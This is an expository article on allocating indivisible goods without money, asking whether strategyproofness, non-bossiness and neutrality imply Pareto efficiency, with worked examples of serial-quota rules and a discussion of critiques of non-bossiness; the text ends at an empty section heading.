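# Do strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality imply Pareto efficiency when indivisible goods are allocated?

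## Allocation rules and the four properties

Economists, and more recently computer scientists, study how to allocate indivisible goods without money. Several people have a claim on goods that cannot usefully be split, such as rooms in a shared house, places in popular courses or a dead parent's paintings, and no one may pay anyone else. Each person, or agent, reports her preferences, and a fixed rule uses the reports to decide who gets what. Only the agent knows whether her report is true. Much of the theory therefore consists of listing properties that a good rule should have and working out which rules have all of them.

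Strategyproofness means that no agent ever gets a bundle she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Non-bossiness means that an agent cannot change what others get without changing what she gets herself. Neutrality means that the names of the goods make no difference. None of these three definitions explicitly requires the outcome to be good for the agents. The fourth property, Pareto efficiency, means that no other feasible allocation is better for some agent and worse for none.

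Whether strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality imply Pareto efficiency depends on how many goods each agent gets and how agents value bundles. Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that when each agent gets one good, the only rules with the three properties are those in which agents choose in a fixed order. Those rules are efficient. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, proved that the implication also holds when agents get several goods and rank bundles lexicographically, provided the rule allocates every good. It does not hold when agents value a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods.

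### Agents, goods and rules

There are n agents, numbered 1 to n, and a set M of m distinct goods. A bundle is a set of goods, possibly empty. An allocation A = (A₁, …, Aₙ) lists one bundle for each agent, and no good appears in two bundles. Agents are selfish, meaning that each is indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same bundle.

An allocation rule f is a function from the agents' reported preferences to an allocation. It uses no lottery, so the same reports always lead to the same allocation. Babaioff and Manaker Morag call such a rule a mechanism, and describe it as truthful if it is strategyproof. Pápai (1996), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation on Private Goods Domains with Indivisibilities*, calls it a social choice function.

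The model comes in two versions. In the first, there are at least as many goods as agents and each agent receives exactly one, as when a college assigns rooms to students. In the second, an agent may receive a bundle of any size, and a rule may leave some goods unallocated. A partition rule is an allocation rule that always gives out every good. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) call this requirement non-wastefulness in *Who Picks First?*, a paper on dividing heirlooms and season tickets.

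A rule that gives nobody anything, whatever the reports, is strategyproof and non-bossy because no misreport changes the outcome. It is also neutral, since renaming the goods leaves the empty bundles unchanged. But it is inefficient, because giving any agent a good would make her better off and nobody worse off. So when agents can receive bundles, the three properties can imply efficiency only for partition rules, which hand out every good. Another option is to allow rules that hold goods back and weaken the efficiency requirement. Hosseini and Larson (2019) do this in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, where a rule that hands out C goods only has to be efficient among allocations that hand out C goods.

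### What agents may prefer

We write S ≻ᵢ T when agent i prefers bundle S to bundle T. We assume preferences are strict, so an agent is never indifferent between two different bundles. Real people sometimes are, but there are two reasons to make the assumption anyway.

If every agent is indifferent among all the goods, renaming the goods leaves every report unchanged, so a neutral rule must choose an outcome that no renaming alters. With at least two goods, the only such outcomes give everything to one agent or nothing to anybody. If each agent must receive exactly one good, no such outcome exists. Chernulich and Yenmez face this problem when they allow ties, so they let a rule select several allocations at once. Strict preferences also make strategyproofness and non-bossiness together equivalent to group strategyproofness, which means that no group can misreport together so that one member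 gains and none loses. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) notes that this equivalence fails with ties.

The preference domain D is the set of preferences an agent may hold and report. When each agent receives one good, D contains all strict rankings of single goods. For example, three goods a, b and c have six possible rankings, including a ≻ b ≻ c.

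Far more preferences are possible over bundles, and most authors restrict them. All the domains below are monotone, meaning that an additional good always makes a bundle better.

Lexicographic preferences are the most rigid. An agent ranks the goods and compares two bundles by the best good that belongs to only one of them. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an heir who prefers any bundle with the house to any bundle without it, and who considers the car only when both bundles include the house or neither does. She would take the house alone over the car and the appliances together.

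Under additive preferences, each good has a value and a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values. Lexicographic preferences are additive preferences in which each good is worth more than all the less valuable goods combined. For example, if a, b and c have values 4, 2 and 1, the preferences are lexicographic, and the agent prefers {a} to {b, c}, which is worth 3. If the values are instead 4, 3 and 2, the agent prefers {b, c}, which is worth 5, so the preferences are additive but not lexicographic.

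A preference is responsive if exchanging one good in a bundle for a good the agent ranks higher always improves the bundle. For an agent with a ≻ b ≻ c, this implies {a, b} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {b, c} and leaves open only the comparison of {a} with {b, c}. Additive values can produce either ranking of those two bundles, so with three goods the responsive and additive domains coincide. With four goods, some responsive preferences are not additive. For example, an agent with a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d may prefer {a} to {b, c} but {b, c, d} to {a, d}, which is responsive but inconsistent with any additive values. Some rules, such as those of Chernulich and Yenmez, use only a ranking of single goods and compare two bundles only where responsiveness determines which is better. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d does not determine whether {a, d} is better than {b, c}, so "efficient" in their sense rules out fewer allocations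 than it does when agents have complete preferences over bundles.

*Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas* (Pápai, 2000) studies two preference domains. In the first, preferences are quantity-monotonic, meaning that an agent prefers any bundle with more goods to any bundle with fewer. The second contains all monotone preferences, including those that treat some goods as complements. For example, let a be a camera, b a novel and c a tripod. An agent may prefer the novel to the tripod when she has neither, but prefer the tripod to the novel once she has the camera.

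Each example in the table lists bundles from best to worst, with abc short for {a, b, c} and the empty bundle left off the end. The last column gives the number of strict preferences over three goods in each domain.

| Domain | Example with three goods | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | abc, ab, ac, a, bc, b, c | 6 |
| Additive | abc, ab, ac, bc, a, b, c | 12 |
| Responsive | abc, ab, ac, bc, a, b, c | 12 |
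| Quantity-monotonic | abc, bc, ab, ac, a, b, c | 36 |
| All monotone | abc, ac, ab, a, bc, b, c | 48 |

Every lexicographic preference is additive, every additive preference is responsive, and every responsive preference is monotone. The quantity-monotonic domain does not fit into this chain of inclusions. With three or more goods, it contains no lexicographic preferences, because a lexicographic agent prefers her favourite good to any two others.

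### The four properties in symbols

A profile ≻ = (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) is a list of reports, one from each agent. At this profile, agent i gets the bundle fᵢ(≻). In the profile (≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ), agent i reports ≻ᵢ′ instead of ≻ᵢ and everyone else reports as before. S ⪰ᵢ T means that i prefers S to T or that S = T.

A rule is strategyproof if, for every profile, every agent i and every alternative report ≻ᵢ′ in D,

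fᵢ(≻) ⪰ᵢ fᵢ(≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ).

The agent does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by telling any lie, whatever the others report, so she doesn't need to know or guess anything about them.

Non-bossiness goes back to a 1981 paper by Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein. For every profile, every i and every ≻ᵢ′,

if fᵢ(≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ) = fᵢ(≻), then f(≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ) = f(≻).

Non-bossiness holds trivially in an election where every voter ranks all the candidates strictly, because no voter is indifferent between two different outcomes. Pápai's thesis observes that the condition does restrict rules for allocating private goods, because a selfish agent does not care how the rule divides the remaining goods among the others.

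For neutrality, let π be a renaming, that is, a one-to-one map from M onto M. For a bundle S, let π(S) be the bundle of renamed goods. For a preference ≻ᵢ, let ≻ᵢ^π be the preference that treats the renamed goods as ≻ᵢ treats the originals, so that π(S) ≻ᵢ^π π(T) exactly when S ≻ᵢ T. A rule is neutral if, for every profile and every π,

f(≻₁^π, …, ≻ₙ^π) = π(f(≻₁, …, ≻ₙ)).

If everyone's report has a and b trading places, then a and b trade places in the outcome and nothing else happens.

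The left-hand side of that equation is defined only if D contains the renamed preferences. D must therefore be closed under renaming, meaning that whenever it contains ≻ᵢ, it also contains ≻ᵢ^π for every π. All the domains above are closed in this way, because none of their defining conditions refers to a particular good.

On other domains, the definition can become very weak if it is applied only to renamings that map D into itself. Suppose two agents each get one good out of a, b and c, and D contains only the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a. The only renaming that keeps both rankings in D is the one that changes nothing, so every rule on this domain is neutral under the restricted definition. This includes the constant rule that always gives b to agent 1 and a to agent 2, which is also strategyproof and non-bossy. But when agent 1 has the first ranking and agent 2 the second, both would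 prefer to swap, so the rule is not Pareto efficient.

Sometimes the goods limit which renamings make sense. Mackin and Xia (2015), in *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains*, consider a seminar in which each of ten students must get one topic and one date. Renaming a topic as a date would produce preferences over impossible pairs, so Mackin and Xia rename only within a category.

A rule f is Pareto efficient if, for every profile ≻, no feasible allocation B satisfies Bᵢ ⪰ᵢ fᵢ(≻) for every agent i and Bⱼ ≻ⱼ fⱼ(≻) for at least one agent j. In the first version of the model, every allocation that gives each agent one good is feasible; in the second, every allocation of disjoint bundles is. B need not be an allocation that the rule selects for some profile, and its bundles need not be the same sizes as those in f(≻).

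### Choosing in a fixed order

The simplest rules with the first three properties let agents choose in turn. In a serial dictatorship somebody fixes the order of the agents before any report comes in, and each agent takes her favourite among what is left. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3 and the reports are

- agent 1: b ≻ a ≻ c
- agent 2: b ≻ c ≻ a
- agent 3: c ≻ b ≻ a.

Agent 1 takes b. Agent 2 also wanted b, but takes c because b is gone. Agent 3 gets a, the good she likes least. The procedure is hard to defend as fair to the agent who chooses last.

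When agents can receive bundles, the same procedure lets each agent take her favourite bundle from what remains. Pápai's thesis studies this version, but there agents may not want some goods and can leave them behind. If preferences are monotone, the first agent takes every good. A serial-quota rule prevents this by fixing an order of the agents and a quota for each, with the quotas summing to at most m. If L is the set of goods remaining when an agent with quota q takes her turn, she gets her most preferred bundle among all T ⊆ L with at most q goods. Under monotone preferences she always fills her quota, so the rule is a partition rule exactly when the quotas sum to m. Chernulich and Yenmez call these rules quota serial dictatorships.

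Take four goods, the order 1, 2, 3, quotas 2, 1 and 1, and lexicographic agents with the rankings

- agent 1: c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b
- agent 2: a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c
- agent 3: b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d.

Agent 1 takes {a, c}, agent 2 takes b because a is gone, and agent 3 gets d. If an agent's preferences are responsive, as lexicographic preferences are, her best bundle of two goods is the two available goods she ranks highest. This need not hold for other preferences. The photographer in the earlier example, choosing first with a quota of two, would take the camera and the tripod and leave the novel, even though she ranks the novel above the tripod when she considers each good on its own.

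Babaioff and Manaker Morag note that all serial-quota rules have the first three properties. The rules are strategyproof because an agent's report doesn't affect which goods are left when her turn comes. Her report only picks a bundle from a fixed menu, and a true report picks the best one. Agent 2, for example, cannot get a by lying, because agent 1 has already taken it. The rules are non-bossy because an agent who changes her report but takes the same bundle leaves the same goods behind. Those before her have already chosen, and those after her face unchanged menus one after another. If agent 1 reports a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d instead, she still takes {a, c}, and the others choose from b and d exactly as before. The rules are neutral because renaming the goods in every report renames the first agent's choice and the goods she leaves in the same way, and the same then holds for each later agent. If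 b and d swap names in all three reports, agent 1 still takes {a, c}, agent 2 now takes d, and agent 3 gets b.

The same approach does not establish the fourth property, Pareto efficiency, for serial-quota rules. In a serial dictatorship where each agent receives one good, agent 1 gets her favorite, so no Pareto improvement can change what she receives. It then follows that none can change what agent 2 receives, and so on for the remaining agents. Under a serial-quota rule, agent 1 gets only the best bundle no larger than her quota. She may prefer a larger bundle, and the agents who hold those goods may be willing to give them up.

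### The question, and why each domain needs its own answer

In either version of the model, let D be a preference domain that is closed under renaming, and let f be an allocation rule defined for every profile of preferences from D. In the version with bundles, f must also be a partition rule. The question is for which domains D every such f that is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral is also Pareto efficient.

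The answer for one domain need not hold for others, even those inside it. Shrinking D weakens the premises, because there are fewer misreports to guard against, fewer pairs of reports to compare for non-bossiness and fewer profiles connected by neutrality. More rules may therefore satisfy the premises, including inefficient ones. But shrinking D also makes the conclusion easier to satisfy, because the rule has to be efficient at fewer profiles.

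An example with three goods from Hosseini and Larson shows how enlarging the domain of preferences can make an efficient rule inefficient. Agent 1 chooses first with a quota of one, and agent 2 gets the other two goods. Of the twelve additive preferences over three goods, six are lexicographic, and in the other six any two goods beat any one. If both agents have lexicographic preferences, the outcome is efficient, because agent 1 has her favourite good and would accept no bundle without it, while agent 2 has all the rest. If both agents prefer any two goods to any one, the outcome is also efficient, because agent 2 will not accept fewer than two goods and agent 1 already has the single good she likes best. But suppose agent 1 prefers any two goods to any one, agent 2 has lexicographic preferences, and both rank a first. Agent 1 takes a and agent 2 gets {b, c}, which is inefficient because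 both would prefer to swap.

A result for a larger domain also need not hold on a smaller one. As Babaioff and Manaker Morag point out, every preference in the domain is also a possible lie, so a larger domain puts more constraints on a strategyproof rule. Removing some preferences may allow rules that could not be extended to the larger domain without losing one of the three properties. The constant rule on two rankings was a crude example. Neutrality excludes it on the domain of all rankings, where the three properties do imply Pareto efficiency by Svensson's theorem.

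## What each property rules out, and why none can be dropped

Svensson's theorem needs all three of its premises. A rule with only two of the properties may give agents goods that they would gladly exchange, and one profile is enough to show this whichever property is missing. Three agents each receive one of the goods a, b and c, and report

- agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c
- agent 2: c ≻ b ≻ a
- agent 3: b ≻ c ≻ a.

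Since the agents have different favourites, the only Pareto efficient allocation gives a to agent 1, c to agent 2 and b to agent 3.

### Three inefficient rules

Without non-bossiness, a strategyproof and neutral rule can be inefficient. Suppose a rule gives agent 1 her favourite of three goods, agent 2 the good that agent 1 ranks second, and agent 3 the good that agent 1 ranks last. The rule is strategyproof because agent 1 gets her favourite by reporting truthfully and the other reports have no effect. It is neutral because it identifies goods only by their place in agent 1's ranking. If agent 1 reports a ≻ b ≻ c, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c, which is inefficient when each prefers the other's good. The rule is bossy because agent 1 could report a ≻ c ≻ b and still get a, but agent 2 would then get c and agent 3 would get b. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give a more extreme version for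 bundles, where agent 1 never gets anything, her favourite good goes to agent 2, and everything else goes to agent 3.

A rule that gives out every good can be bossy only when there are at least three agents. With two, whatever one agent does not get goes to the other, so the rule is non-bossy, as Thomson notes in *Non-bossiness* (2014).

Without strategyproofness, a rule can be non-bossy and neutral but inefficient. An example is the rule in which agents take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, and each receives the remaining good that she ranks lowest. At the same profile, agent 1 gets c, agent 2 gets a and agent 3 gets b. This is inefficient because everyone would have her favourite if agents 1 and 2 swapped. The rule is a serial dictatorship applied to reversed rankings, so it is non-bossy and neutral for the same reasons as any serial dictatorship. Agents have no reason to report truthfully,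 though. Each does best by reversing her ranking, and if all of them do, the outcome is efficient for their true preferences.

Without neutrality, a rule can ignore the agents' reports and still be strategyproof and non-bossy. Suppose a rule always gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3. If agent 1 likes a best, agent 2 likes c best and agent 3 likes b best, all three could get their favourites by trading, so the rule is not Pareto efficient.

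### Rules that hold goods back

The rule that gives nobody anything is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral, but it wastes every good. A less wasteful example lets three agents choose one good each from a set of four and discards the last. Under monotone preferences, any of the three would be better off if they also received the discarded good.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that, on any domain of strict, monotone preferences that is closed under renaming and contains the lexicographic preferences, the rules with all three properties are exactly the serial-quota rules. The quotas may sum to less than m, in which case the rule wastes the same number of goods at every profile. The proof treats the wasted goods as the bundle of an extra agent who comes last and whose report makes no difference.

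When agents can receive bundles, the result therefore needs a fourth premise, that the rule gives out every good. Svensson's theorem doesn't need this premise because each agent in its model must receive exactly one good, which rules out the empty allocation.

The fourth premise makes sense only if agents want the goods. Korpeoglu (2017), in *Allocation of an indivisible object on the full preference domain*, studies a single object that some agents may prefer not to receive. A rule can then fail by keeping the object when somebody wants it or by giving it to somebody who doesn't. Requiring the rule always to give the object away would prevent the first failure but guarantee the second whenever nobody wants it.

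### Efficient rules that lack one of the properties

The converse fails too. A rule can be efficient and have any two of the properties without having the third.

A rule can be strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient without being neutral. Suppose agent 1 chooses first from three goods, a, b and c. If she takes a, agent 2 chooses next, and otherwise agent 3 does. Each agent takes her favourite of the goods left, so the outcome is efficient. No one gains by lying, because agent 1 gets her favourite and the other two cannot influence when they choose. The rule is non-bossy because agent 1 can change the order only by taking a different good. If everyone reports a ≻ b ≻ c, agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c. If a and b trade places in all three reports, agent 1 takes b, agent 3 chooses next and takes a, and agent 2 gets c. A neutral rule would have given agent 2 a. In *Strategyproof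 and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001), Pápai calls rules of this kind sequential dictatorships, because the order is determined as the agents choose.

A bossy rule can also be efficient. One example starts with the rule in which agent 1's ranking distributes the other two goods, then lets agents 2 and 3 swap whenever both reports favour it. The new rule is efficient at every profile, because agent 1 gets her favourite and the other two make any swap that helps both. It is still neutral. It is also still strategyproof, because an agent who hides her wish to swap can only miss a good exchange. But it is still bossy, because when agents 2 and 3 both prefer b to c, agent 1's ranking determines which of them gets b.

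With four agents and four goods, a neutral rule can even let reports determine the choosing order. Agents 1 and 2 choose first, in that order. If they rank the same good last, agent 3 chooses before agent 4, and otherwise agent 4 chooses before agent 3. Suppose the reports are

- agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- agent 2: b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d
- agents 3 and 4: c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b.

Agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, agent 3 takes c and agent 4 gets d. If agent 2 reports b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c, she still gets b, but agent 4 takes c and agent 3 gets d. The outcome at each profile is that of some serial dictatorship, so it is efficient. No agent can improve her position in the order by lying, and renaming the goods does not affect whether two agents agree on the worst one.

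The rule compares two reports because, under neutrality, the order cannot depend on agent 1's ranking alone. Any ranking of the goods can be turned into any other by renaming the goods, so if one ranking by agent 1 put agent 3 ahead of agent 4, neutrality would require every ranking by agent 1 to do the same. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) contains a simpler bossy rule, in which the order of agents 2 and 3 depends on whether agent 1 ranks a particular good x second. That rule is efficient and strategyproof, but it is also not neutral, because it treats x differently from the other goods.

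Finally, an efficient rule need not be strategyproof. Under the immediate acceptance rule, or Boston mechanism, each agent first applies for her favourite good. Each good goes permanently to one of its applicants, and those who got nothing then apply for their second choices, and so on. The rule is neutral if the applicant with the lowest number always wins. Suppose agents 1 and 2 report a ≻ b ≻ c and agent 3 reports b ≻ a ≻ c. Agent 1 gets a and agent 3 gets b in the first round, which leaves c for agent 2. Agent 2 would have got b, which she prefers to c, if she had ranked it first. The outcome is still efficient for the reported preferences, because agents who succeed in the first round get their favourites, and anyone who succeeds later gets her favourite among the goods not taken in earlier rounds. Thomson notes that the rule is non-bossy.

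### The case for strategyproofness

People choose an allocation rule for what it does with true preferences. Thomson observes that if the reports are false, the rule is likely to make the wrong decision, and working out what it actually does requires a full analysis of the game the agents are playing.

Strategyproofness rules out Round Robin, in which agents take turns picking one good at a time. Babaioff and Manaker Morag confirm that this procedure is neutral and non-bossy and gives out every good, but an agent can gain by lying. Suppose two agents share four goods and agent 1 picks first. Her ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and agent 2's is b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a. If both pick truthfully, agent 1 gets a and c. If she takes b first, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 can still take a on her next turn because agent 2 ranks it last. She then has a and b, which she prefers to a and c.

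Pápai defends strategyproofness against the objection that it is too strong, since it might be enough for honesty to be best against the reports that others are likely to make. The weaker requirements, Pápai argues, depend on what agents know. A Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's report is best given the others' actual reports, presupposes that the agents know one another's preferences. The Bayesian version assumes only that they know how likely various preferences are, but its results typically depend on knowing those probabilities exactly. A planner who cannot count on such knowledge has good reason to study strategyproof rules, "however gloomy the results may be".

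### The dispute over non-bossiness

Non-bossiness is harder to defend. Thomson (*Social Choice and Welfare*, 2016) examines the usual reasons for requiring it and rejects most of them. He argues that the property sometimes does too little to serve the purposes given for it, and sometimes excludes rules that serve those purposes well.

The name "non-bossiness" can be misleading, because a dictator who takes whatever she likes is usually non-bossy. In the example that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein used to introduce the idea, the "bossy" agent 1 always receives nothing, but her preferences decide whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets everything. Selfish agents gain nothing from controlling what others receive.

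Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein defended non-bossiness as a form of simplicity. Many rules for dividing divisible goods, including competitive markets, depend only on the rates at which agents would trade small amounts of one good for another at the bundles they receive. If preferences change but these rates do not, the allocation stays the same. Bossy rules, they argued, cannot be simple in this way. Thomson answers with a market in which agent 1's preferences affect the prices, and through them the other agents' bundles, without changing her own. The argument also does not carry over to indivisible goods, because agents cannot trade a small amount of an indivisible good.

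A different argument from simplicity does carry over. Pycia and Ünver, in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, prove that a condition they call auditability implies non-bossiness, so a planner who wants auditable rules has a reason to avoid bossy ones. Thomson's general objection still has some force here, since such a planner could require auditability itself. Decisions can also be made checkable in other ways. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) considers goods in several categories, each with its own priority list, and suggests publishing the cut-off rank for each category. An agent who got nothing can then check that she did not rank above the cut-off in any category for which she was eligible.

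Korpeoglu classes non-bossiness as a fairness property, along with the absence of a dictator, but then proves that every efficient and non-bossy rule for a single object has a dictator. This result makes it harder to see non-bossiness as a matter of fairness. Thomson holds that non-bossiness has nothing to do with how evenly a rule distributes goods, because serial dictatorships are non-bossy and violate all the standard conditions of fair distribution.

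Non-bossiness is more closely linked to solidarity, the idea that when one agent's preferences change, the others should all gain or all lose together. Suppose a rule respects solidarity and is efficient, and agent 1's preferences change but her bundle does not. The others still share the same goods. If they all gained, the old allocation would have been inefficient, and if they all lost, the new one would be. With strict preferences, nobody's bundle changes, which is what non-bossiness requires. Thomson objects that someone who cares about solidarity has no reason to limit it to cases where agent 1's bundle stays the same. Without that limit, serial dictatorships violate solidarity. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and switches from a to b, while agent 2, who chooses next, ranks b ≻ c ≻ a and agent 3 ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. Agent 2 drops from b to c, and agent 3 moves up from c to a. The argument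 from solidarity is also weak here because it assumes the efficiency that non-bossiness is supposed to help prove.

Protection against collusion is a better reason to require non-bossiness. If agent 1 can improve agent 2's bundle without changing her own, agent 2 may offer her something to do it. The scheme is especially safe under a strategyproof rule, because agent 2 can keep telling the truth and agent 1's bundle stays the same. But Thomson asks why a rule should protect only against this kind of collusion. Two agents could also lie together. Non-bossiness doesn't stop agent 1 from accepting a worse bundle in return for a larger bribe. And if agents can make transfers after the rule has run, two of them can carry out any mutually beneficial exchange that remains, without lying.

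The objection about joint lies has a good answer in the models relevant here. When preferences are strict, strategyproofness and non-bossiness are together equivalent to group strategyproofness, and *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) extends this equivalence to allocation problems with arbitrary constraints. So non-bossiness adds exactly what is needed to stop groups from profiting by misreporting, though it does not stop bribes. Thomson would rather require group strategyproofness explicitly, but doubts that large groups could coordinate their lies in practice.

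Another defence of non-bossiness is that agents may not be purely selfish. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023), which deals with allocation using money, presents non-bossiness as robustness to secondary goals. The same reasoning works without money. Suppose an agent cares first about her own bundle and only then about helping a friend or spiting a rival. Under a strategyproof rule with strict preferences, any lie that changes her bundle makes it worse. If the rule is also non-bossy, a lie that leaves her bundle unchanged has no effect on anyone else's. Honesty is therefore best for her whatever her secondary goals are. Thomson considers such agents but points out that the models in which people impose non-bossiness do not include them, though real siblings dividing an estate may well care what the others receive.

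Thomson also argues that non-bossiness can be harmful. When one agent's preferences change, some goods become scarcer, and that may justify changing the other agents' bundles even if hers should stay the same. In Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the runner-up can change the winner's price without affecting her own outcome. Requiring non-bossiness would exclude this auction and the deferred acceptance rule that many school systems use, although both are strategyproof. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) adds a case in which non-bossiness conflicts with efficiency. More than two agents divide one divisible good, and each agent's share depends on her own preferences only through her favourite amount. If everyone's favourite amount is the whole, at least two agents get less than that. The preferences of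 those two can change so that each still likes the whole best but both would prefer some other division of their combined shares to the current one. Their shares stay the same because their favourite amounts have not changed, and non-bossiness then keeps all the other shares the same, so the outcome is now inefficient.

These losses are smaller when a rule must also be neutral and cannot use money. Vickrey's auction uses payments, and deferred acceptance is of interest mainly when different schools have different priorities, which makes it non-neutral. The neutral bossy rules described earlier depend on shared last choices, and few planners would want to use them. It is unclear whether better ones exist, and Babaioff and Manaker Morag suggest future research on strategyproof rules without non-bossiness.

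Thomson accepts two reasons for using non-bossiness. Many other desirable properties imply it, so a rule that violates it violates all of them too. It also makes proofs manageable, though he hopes it will be needed for this only temporarily. It plays this second role in the efficiency theorems. But a planner who sees no other merit in non-bossiness gains little from those theorems and would do better to require efficiency directly.

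### When the names of goods should matter

Neutrality is easy to accept when goods have no history, because treating goods a and b differently requires a reason, and their catalogue numbers are not one. Babaioff and Manaker Morag point out that the main fairness criteria for indivisible goods do not depend on the goods' names, and neither do familiar procedures such as Round Robin and "cut and choose".

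A neutral rule cannot respect prior ownership. Suppose one person owns house a, another owns house b, and either may refuse a trade. If both prefer a, its owner keeps it. A neutral rule would then have to give b to that same person if both preferred b, but b's owner would refuse. Svensson and Larsson (2000), in *Strategy-Proof and Nonbossy Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Money*, similarly find that when there is also money to distribute, neutrality leads to serial dictatorship, while ensuring that nobody loses by taking part leads to a procedure for exchange among owners.

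Neutrality also conflicts with reserving goods for particular people. Suppose a school has one seat for local children and one open to all, and a child from elsewhere gets the open seat. If the two seats swap places in every child's reported ranking, a neutral rule must give that child the reserved seat.

Treating the title deeds or the reservations as part of the input can restore neutrality in such cases. If a and b are swapped in the deeds as well as in the reports, a rule that protects owners will swap them in the outcome. But this version of neutrality is much weaker, because it compares situations with different owners and places few restrictions on a rule while ownership stays fixed. The efficiency proofs need the stronger version because they rename goods only in the reports.

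Even without prior claims, a planner may know something about the goods that she can't use under a neutral rule. An executor dividing a house and ten pieces of furniture between two heirs, for example, could let the first heir choose either the house or all the furniture, and give the second heir the rest. This rule is strategyproof and gives out everything, and the division is reasonable if the house is worth about as much as the furniture. It isn't neutral, because it singles out the house. Babaioff and Manaker Morag note that the only neutral and strategyproof partition rules for two agents let one of them pick a fixed number of goods and give the other the rest. If that number is five, the first heir could take the house and four pieces of furniture.

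## What strategyproofness and non-bossiness give together

Strategyproofness and non-bossiness each restrict what happens when one agent changes her report. Together they also limit what a rule can do when everyone's report changes, because the reports can be changed one at a time. The efficiency proofs rely on this combined property, which is called monotonicity.

### Monotonicity

Suppose a rule selects the allocation A at a profile ≻, and the agents then change their reports without moving any bundle from below their own to above it. A monotonic rule still selects A. In symbols, if f(≻) = A and, for every agent i and every bundle S,

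S ≻ᵢ′ Aᵢ implies S ≻ᵢ Aᵢ,

then f(≻′) = A. For example, an agent who reports a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and gets b may move b to the top or reverse c and d. All that matters is that c and d stay below b, as they do in eight of the 24 possible rankings.

Every strategyproof and non-bossy rule is monotonic on any domain of strict preferences. To prove this, let the agents switch from ≻ to ≻′ one at a time, starting with agent 1. Let A₁ be her bundle before her switch and S her bundle after it. By strategyproofness, an agent with true preference ≻₁ cannot gain by reporting ≻₁′, so A₁ ⪰₁ S. Likewise, an agent with true preference ≻₁′ cannot gain by reporting ≻₁, so S ⪰₁′ A₁. If S and A₁ were different bundles, then S ≻₁′ A₁, because preferences are strict. But every bundle that ≻₁′ ranks above A₁ was already above it in ≻₁, so S ≻₁ A₁, which contradicts A₁ ⪰₁ S. Agent 1 therefore keeps her bundle.

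So far the argument has used only strategyproofness, in both directions, and has shown only that agent 1 keeps her bundle. Non-bossiness now implies that the others keep their bundles too, so the rule still selects A. The same argument applies as each of the other agents switches in turn, so f(≻′) = A after n switches.

Without non-bossiness, the argument shows only that agent 1's own bundle stays the same. In an example from Pycia and Ünver, agent 1 chooses first from a, b and c. Agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 ranks b above c, and otherwise agent 3 does. If everyone reports a ≻ b ≻ c, agent 2 gets b. If agent 1 reverses b and c, she still gets a, but agent 3 gets b. Without strategyproofness, even agent 1's own bundle can change. Under the earlier rule that gives each agent in turn the good she ranks lowest, agent 1 gets c if she reports a ≻ b ≻ c, but b if she moves c to the top.

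Root and Ahn use an observation of Barberà's in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* that makes the lemma easier to see. Under a strategyproof rule, the other agents' reports determine a menu of bundles for agent 1, and she receives the bundle on it that her own report ranks highest. If A₁ is the best bundle on the menu under ≻₁, it is still the best under ≻₁′, because no bundle ranked below A₁ has moved above it.

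The proof uses only profiles of old and new reports, so the domain doesn't have to contain any other preferences. The lemma therefore holds for lexicographic and additive preferences, and for larger domains.

### Lying in groups

Strategyproofness rules out gains for an agent who lies alone, but several agents might still gain by lying together. A group G can manipulate a rule at the profile ≻ if its members have reports ≻′_G such that

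fᵢ(≻′_G, ≻₋G) ⪰ᵢ fᵢ(≻) for every i in G, and fⱼ(≻′_G, ≻₋G) ≻ⱼ fⱼ(≻) for some j in G.

Here ≻₋G stands for the reports of everyone outside the group. A rule is group strategyproof if no group can manipulate it at any profile.

In Pycia and Ünver's example, agents 1 and 3 can jointly manipulate the rule when everyone's true ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. If agent 1 reports a ≻ c ≻ b and agent 3 tells the truth, agent 3 gets b instead of c and agent 1 still gets a.

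Some authors define group strategyproofness as ruling out only misreports from which every member of the group gains. Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, prefers this definition because it makes clear that each member has an incentive to take part. Pycia and Ünver's rule satisfies this weaker condition. Agent 1 always gets her favourite good, so she can never gain, and any group without her faces a fixed choosing order that it cannot manipulate. The weaker condition therefore allows some bossy rules, while the stronger one used here excludes them because it also counts misreports that help some members and leave the others no worse off.

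With strict preferences, group strategyproofness implies both strategyproofness and non-bossiness on every domain. Strategyproofness is group strategyproofness for groups of one. To prove non-bossiness, suppose it fails, so that agent i can switch from ≻ᵢ to ≻ᵢ′ and keep her bundle while agent j's bundle changes from S to T. Since preferences are strict, j prefers either S or T. If j prefers T, the two agents can manipulate the rule when i's true preference is ≻ᵢ by having i report ≻ᵢ′. If j prefers S, they can manipulate it when i's true preference is ≻ᵢ′ by having i report ≻ᵢ. In both cases, i gets the same bundle as she would by telling the truth, and j reports truthfully.

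### The report that the converse needs

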